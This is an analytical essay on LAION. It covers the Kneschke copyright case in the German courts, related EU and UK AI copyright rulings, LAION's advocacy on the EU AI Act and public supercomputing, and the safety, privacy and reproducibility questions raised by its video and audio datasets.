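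D Young & Co's *Robert Kneschke v LAION eV* notes that the Regional Court read "scientific purposes" broadly. Under the court's reasoning, almost anyone who gives away a useful dataset could claim the exception. LAION has a stronger claim because its members also trained models on the data and published the results, including the comparison with OpenAI's CLIP.

Both courts considered LAION non-commercial because it gives the dataset away. Commercial use by others did not change this, and the Higher Regional Court said donations did not either.

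Critics call it "data laundering" when a nonprofit collects material under a research exception and companies then build products with it. The one safeguard in Section 60d is that a research organisation cannot use the exception if it works with a private company that has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results, and Kneschke had to prove both conditions.

Kneschke pointed to a company that he said had financed the dataset and that employed one of LAION's co-founders and another member. The published judgment does not name the company, but the description fits LAION's sponsor Stability AI. The Regional Court found that employing these two people did not prove the company had decisive influence over LAION, and that he had not claimed the company received preferential access.

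The photographer also produced a 2021 chat in which, he said, a LAION co-founder agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000. The Regional Court did not decide whether that would count as preferential access, because it saw no sign that the company had decisive influence over LAION. It noted that LAION's personal ties were to other companies. The Higher Regional Court likewise found that neither the $5,000 nor donated computing power amounted to control over LAION's research. It said that members who worked for Google or Stability AI would matter only if they controlled LAION on their employer's behalf.

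The courts were probably right that Kneschke had not proved control, but the laundering criticism does not depend on control. When a dataset is free for everyone, no company needs preferential access, so the safeguard does not cover the arrangement critics object to.

LAION publishes only links, which limits the laundering because a company that trains on the pictures needs its own legal basis for copying them. A commercial developer cannot use section 60d and has to respect reservations under section 44b. That is harder than it could be because LAION's list does not record which websites had reserved their rights.

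The criticism is also legally weaker if the Higher Regional Court is right about section 44b, because that section would have allowed a company to make the same copy in 2021 without a nonprofit's help.

### The three-step test

Under a 2001 EU directive, all these exceptions may apply only in certain special cases and must not interfere with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests. Kneschke argued that mass copying for generative AI fails this test because it makes it possible to replace human authors.

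Both courts looked only at the copy LAION had made. The Regional Court found that checking a picture against its caption does not reduce what the photographer can earn from it, and noted that Kneschke had not claimed it did. The court refused to count later competition from AI-generated pictures, because any mining might one day contribute to a competing model and Kneschke's view would therefore rule out all mining.

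The Higher Regional Court agreed. It added that LAION had needed the copy for its analysis and had acted non-commercially, and that the rights holder had a chance to opt out. LAION does not owe Kneschke a fee either, because lawmakers chose not to require payment under the exception.

The weakness of this approach is that a court that examines only the initial copying will never find the harm Kneschke fears, because that harm comes at the end of the process. The approach is acceptable only if courts examine training and generated pictures just as closely when somebody sues over those.

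The argument about opting out is also weak. The agency had tried to opt out in clear words, but failed because of the form it used, under a provision that was new in 2021. The argument also cannot support section 60d, which gives rightholders no opt-out.

### The Federal Court of Justice

The Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal, as it announced in *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). The Federal Court of Justice heard the case (I ZR 281/25) on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and stressed that only the dataset was at issue, according to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute.

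Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining, because it showed whether image and text matched. The German wording favours LAION, since section 44b covers the analysis of "one or more" works. The EU definition refers more generally to analysing "text and data in digital form", which makes Kneschke's position slightly easier to defend. Still, LAION repeated the comparison billions of times, so it is hard to argue that it did not evaluate large amounts of data.

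If the EU directive leaves questions open, the Federal Court of Justice must refer them to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the German court as "poised" to refer questions about data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and research.

The judges did not set a date for their decision at the hearing, but *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) has since reported that it is due on 17 December 2026. The judges could refer the case to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg instead of giving a judgment, and Kneschke and LAION would then have to wait for that court's answer before the German court ruled.

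The EU Court of Justice is already considering a related case, C-250/25, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company accuses Google of using its news articles for the Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. Such opinions are not binding, but the judges often follow them. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid way to opt out. He thinks even terms of use may be enough if current web crawlers can interpret them reliably.

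That is close to the Higher Regional Court's standard. If the judges adopt it and apply it to the technology of 2021, their ruling would probably help LAION. Developers who collect pictures today would have a harder time ignoring a plain-language notice.

### Training is a separate question

Even a final victory for LAION would not settle whether companies may train models on the pictures it lists. The lawyer Fabian Reinholz told Law360 (2024) that the first ruling was "not a general placet" for AI training. Szpunar thinks the mining exception usually covers training if developers avoid obviously illegal sources and respect rights holders' reservations. But he added this only for completeness, since nobody had shown that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles.

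On 11 November 2025, a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's models contained copies of lyrics from nine German songs. GEMA, which manages music rights, had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics in response to simple questions. According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), section 44b covers copies made while building training data but not those made while training the model. The case has gone to appeal.

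In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against the developer of a music generator. It prohibited the company from copying the songs for training, even in the United States (LG München I, 2026). ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing August 2026* (2026) reports that the judges applied both German and American copyright law.

In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because the model did not store Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the model's training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

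Before these rulings, Pesch argued that training counts as mining because it extracts information from works, but that a model that memorises a work almost completely goes beyond what the exception allows. Researchers have recovered near-complete training pictures from some image generators. Results for one model do not carry over to another, so a photographer who sued over training would need evidence about the particular model.

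## What does LAION want from open AI, and do its arguments hold?

LAION wants governments to pay for large AI models that anyone can study and use, and it wants EU law to exempt open projects from duties meant for commercial products. Its argument that science needs open data is strong, but its argument that openness makes AI safe is weaker, because nobody can withdraw a dataset or model that others have already copied.

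### A CERN for AI

In March 2023 an open letter called for a moratorium on AI research. LAION instead wanted more research, done in public. On 29 March, *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build a supercomputing centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The centre would have at least 100,000 AI processors, and elected institutions in the member countries would oversee it. Its models would be open source, and researchers could examine the training data. In undated slides, LAION put the cost at about $5 billion.

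The petition also asked for safety laboratories where experts would study dangerous developments and design countermeasures, with graded security levels like those of biology laboratories. It argued that during a pause, companies and states would continue their work in secret while public researchers lost the ability to examine advanced systems. Schuhmann told Sifted, a European start-up news site, that legislating to slow AI down was "a lost battle because models will get more powerful anyway".

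A commenter on the petition's page disagreed, writing that developers must first make sure the goals of highly capable AI match human values. LAION's argument works only if a pause would bind public researchers but not companies. It therefore depends on a prediction that governments would fail to enforce the pause on companies, and the petition gives no evidence for that.

The petition collected 3,627 signatures. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) marks it as never submitted but also gives a submission date of 1 June 2023. A later think-tank plan, Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, proposes a more cautious version of the idea, with several levels of security and only an "adaptive approach to open source". LAION had not explained how one centre could both contain dangerous systems and publish its models.

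### The appeals to the EU

LAION next turned to the EU's AI Act, then in draft. Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) points out that neither the European Commission's proposal nor the member states' position treated open-source AI as a separate category. The European Parliament wanted to add rules for foundation models, the large models that others adapt for many purposes.

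On 28 April 2023 LAION published *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. It asked Parliament to exempt open models, where appropriate, from rules intended for closed commercial services, and to match the remaining rules to each model's risk. It also asked Parliament to build public supercomputers. Supporters included ELLIS (a network of European AI researchers), the German AI Association, and Robin Rombach, who co-developed Stable Diffusion.

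On 26 July, LAION, Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face and Open Future joined EleutherAI in a policy paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Its last request was again for proportional rules on foundation models. In *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, GitHub explained the worry that the Act might treat volunteers' unfinished components like commercial products.

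LAION wrote to Parliament again in September. *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) asked the EU to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

LAION's blog lists no LAION policy paper from 2025 or 2026, but LAION did join more than 40 organisations in the Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* (2025), prepared with Mozilla and addressed to the French president, the German chancellor and the president of the European Commission. The letter asked for public money, easier access to public supercomputers, and government purchasing rules that do not favour closed software. It asked only for data that was publicly funded, in the public domain or otherwise non-sensitive public-sector material, whereas LAION itself collects from the whole web.

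### What the AI Act gives open models

LAION got much of what it asked for, though its influence is hard to separate from that of the other groups. The EU AI Act exempts open general-purpose models from some duties. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

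| Duty of the model's provider | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Policy for respecting EU copyright law, including opt-outs | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Risk testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Applies |

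The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. LAION's own models used far less. The biggest run listed in *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026), the paper on LAION's new video dataset, took about 1.9 × 10²⁰, some 50,000 times less than the threshold.

These duties fall on model providers, so they don't affect LAION's lists of links, but developers who train on those lists have to describe their data and respect opt-outs. The Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers may still be liable if they publish their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face.

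The Act falls well short of what LAION wanted on training data, which its April letter counted as part of an open-source release. To qualify for the exemption, a company only has to publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information about its design and use, under a free licence. It can keep the data secret apart from the summary. Meta's Llama models have public weights and undisclosed data, and LAION complained in 2024 that nobody can reproduce research on them.

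### The newer releases

LAION's work now extends beyond image datasets. LAION's *Blog* lists LeoLM, a family of German-language models; LAION-DISCO-12M, a list of 12 million links to YouTube samples; and EmoNet, a set of open tools, made with Intel, for emotionally intelligent AI. EmoNet illustrates the difference between technology and application, because the EU AI Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools but still allows researchers to develop the technology.

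The two latest datasets are much larger. Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *LAION-Audio-XL*, describe the audio collection.

| | LAION-BVD | LAION-Audio-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Released | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Size | 1.3 billion video links; 80 million downloaded videos (13.5 million hours) | 365 million audio-text pairs (1.39 million hours) |
| Sources | YouTube (97.1% of downloads), Dailymotion, Vimeo | Mostly YouTube videos with Creative Commons licences; also Common Crawl and academic datasets |
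| Format | Links, captions, clips and still frames; full videos on request | Audio where the source's licence allows redistribution; links and captions for audio LAION crawled itself |
| Terms | Non-commercial research only | Vary with the source |

(LAION's download pages give 10 million hours for the videos, but 80 million videos with an average length of 10.1 minutes come to about 13.5 million.)

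The paper on the video dataset gives no sign that LAION applied the main lesson of Re-LAION-5B. In 2024 LAION concluded that filters alone cannot keep abuse material out of web datasets, and urged everyone who builds them to check against hash lists from groups like the IWF and C3P. Two years later, Hochlehnert and colleagues describe checking 134 video captions by hand for accuracy but mention no check against hash lists. They write that they added no safety filters during collection because the three video platforms moderate their content. Those platforms are probably safer than the open web, but, as Thiel had warned, platform moderation can miss older uploads.

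Privacy is also a concern. "People & Blogs" is the largest category of videos, at 22%. Deleting a family video from YouTube does not remove it from LAION's downloads.

LAION's *FAQ* still tells people who want their media removed that LAION neither stores nor distributes any. This is out of date, because LAION's *Dataset Versions* offers collections "including raw media files", and *Access BVD-RAW* explains how to obtain the full videos. Applicants name their institution, describe their research and accept the terms of use. GRASS, an outside data service, then copies the files from LAION's storage and may charge up to $2.50 per terabyte.

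The Hamburg judgments concerned a copy made to check a caption, so they do not settle whether LAION may distribute videos like this. Section 60d lets researchers share their copies only with a limited group for joint research, or with individuals who check the quality of the work.

LAION was more careful about rights in the audio dataset. All the YouTube audio comes from videos whose uploaders had chosen a licence that permits reuse, although an uploader may not own everything in a video. Hash lists of abuse images would be little help with sound. Wijngaard and colleagues describe removing silent files, duplicates and recordings used in standard tests, but these steps don't protect the people speaking. Speech makes up 44.8% of the collection, and the researchers used software to estimate speakers' age, gender and emotions.

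### Reproducible science

Jitsev told Helmholtz that companies do not publish their results in a form other scientists can reproduce, so nobody can independently check how they made a model or what data they used. LAION's work supports this argument well. OpenCLIP let researchers trace differences between models to their training data, and the new datasets allow similar experiments with video and sound. In one matched comparison, video models of the same design averaged 62.3 points when trained on 10 million LAION-BVD clips and 60.2 when trained on 10 million heavily filtered clips from InternVid, until then the largest open collection of its kind.

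Outsiders need computing power as well as data to repeat the work, as LAION's own researchers acknowledge. Mehdi Cherti said in the Helmholtz interview that even fairly small training runs quickly need 300,000 processor-hours, or 34 years on a single processor. LAION wants public supercomputers to provide that computing power. This has partly happened. Hochlehnert and colleagues used several publicly funded machines, including JUPITER at Jülich and LEONARDO in Italy.

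Dead links are a harder problem. The team tried to download 130 million videos and got only 80 million. Keeping copies makes later experiments repeatable, but material deleted from the web then stays in the dataset, even if the people in it want it removed.

The audio dataset is not fully open either. LAION selected the final set from 500 million recordings, about 94% of which were captioned by two AI models, Qwen3-Omni and MOSS-Audio. Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Omni, has not released its training data. LAION had the same problem in 2021 with CLIP, whose training data OpenAI had not released.

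Still, this is LAION's best argument, because even imperfect open data lets scientists test explanations they could otherwise only guess at.

### Inspection by outsiders

LAION argues that an open dataset "empowers anyone to inspect and see what's inside". The Stanford study supports this, because Thiel could not have searched a company's private training data. But his search came two years after the first outside warning and more than a year after Stable Diffusion's public release.

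Thiel argued that LAION could have asked a child-safety organisation to check the links before publishing them. *Neglected Risks* (2025), a paper on children's images in datasets, cites audits that found hateful language and images in LAION data even after filtering for sexual content. Outside inspection also depends on someone having the time and money to do it, and offenders can search a public list as easily as auditors can.

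LAION thanked Thiel and called for continuous public scrutiny. It also suggested a shared initiative to give dataset builders access to hash lists. This is a sensible response because checking before release protects people, and openness afterwards lets others verify the result. When a company checks its data in private, as Amazon did, outsiders can't verify the result. LAION's video dataset is open to scrutiny, but there is no sign that it was checked before release.

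### European independence

In the April 2023 letter, LAION warned that Europe could come to depend on "a handful of foreign and proprietary firms". When it announced LAION-BVD, it again complained that large video datasets are concentrated in a few companies, most of them American.

Those companies also benefit from free data. Besides Imagen, LAION's own slides list Make-A-Video, Meta's video generator, as using LAION-400M. A rich company can probably do more with a free dataset than a university can, because it has more computers and private data to add. Open projects also depend on these companies. LeoLM's developers, for example, built it on Meta's Llama 2.

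Limiting LAION-BVD to non-commercial research is a partial answer, but it works against LAION's aims. In its 2023 letters, LAION promised that openness would help small European companies. The new terms exclude those companies, while Google loses little because it owns YouTube.

In *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, the Centre for Future Generations agrees that openness can make Europe more independent but would not require it everywhere. It recommends that public bodies prefer European open models where these bring clear benefits, and remain free to buy closed ones that are much better. This position is more convincing than LAION's because open models make it easier to leave a supplier but do not provide the computers or the money to build a rival.

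### Safety through many eyes

In its September 2023 letter, LAION compared open AI to Linux, the open-source operating system, whose worldwide community finds and fixes security flaws. The comparison works for finding flaws but not for fixing them. Linux users install fixes because they want their computers to be safe, but someone who uses an old image model to make abuse images has no reason to replace it.

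Models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed popular with offenders after Runway withdrew the original. LAION admits that it, too, has no control over old copies of its datasets.

LAION's main reply is that secrecy is more dangerous, because closed developers make mistakes that nobody else can see. That is a good reason to give outside researchers access, but they can have it without a public download. LAION itself gives only approved applicants access to its video archive.

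LAION also wants the law to punish harmful uses instead of restricting the technology. Police can enforce such a law if they can identify the user, but that is difficult when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

LAION does not ask for complete openness for the most dangerous systems. Its April 2023 letter proposed testing them in an isolated environment "with robust security controls". The letter did not say who would decide whether to release a system after testing, or what should happen to one that failed.
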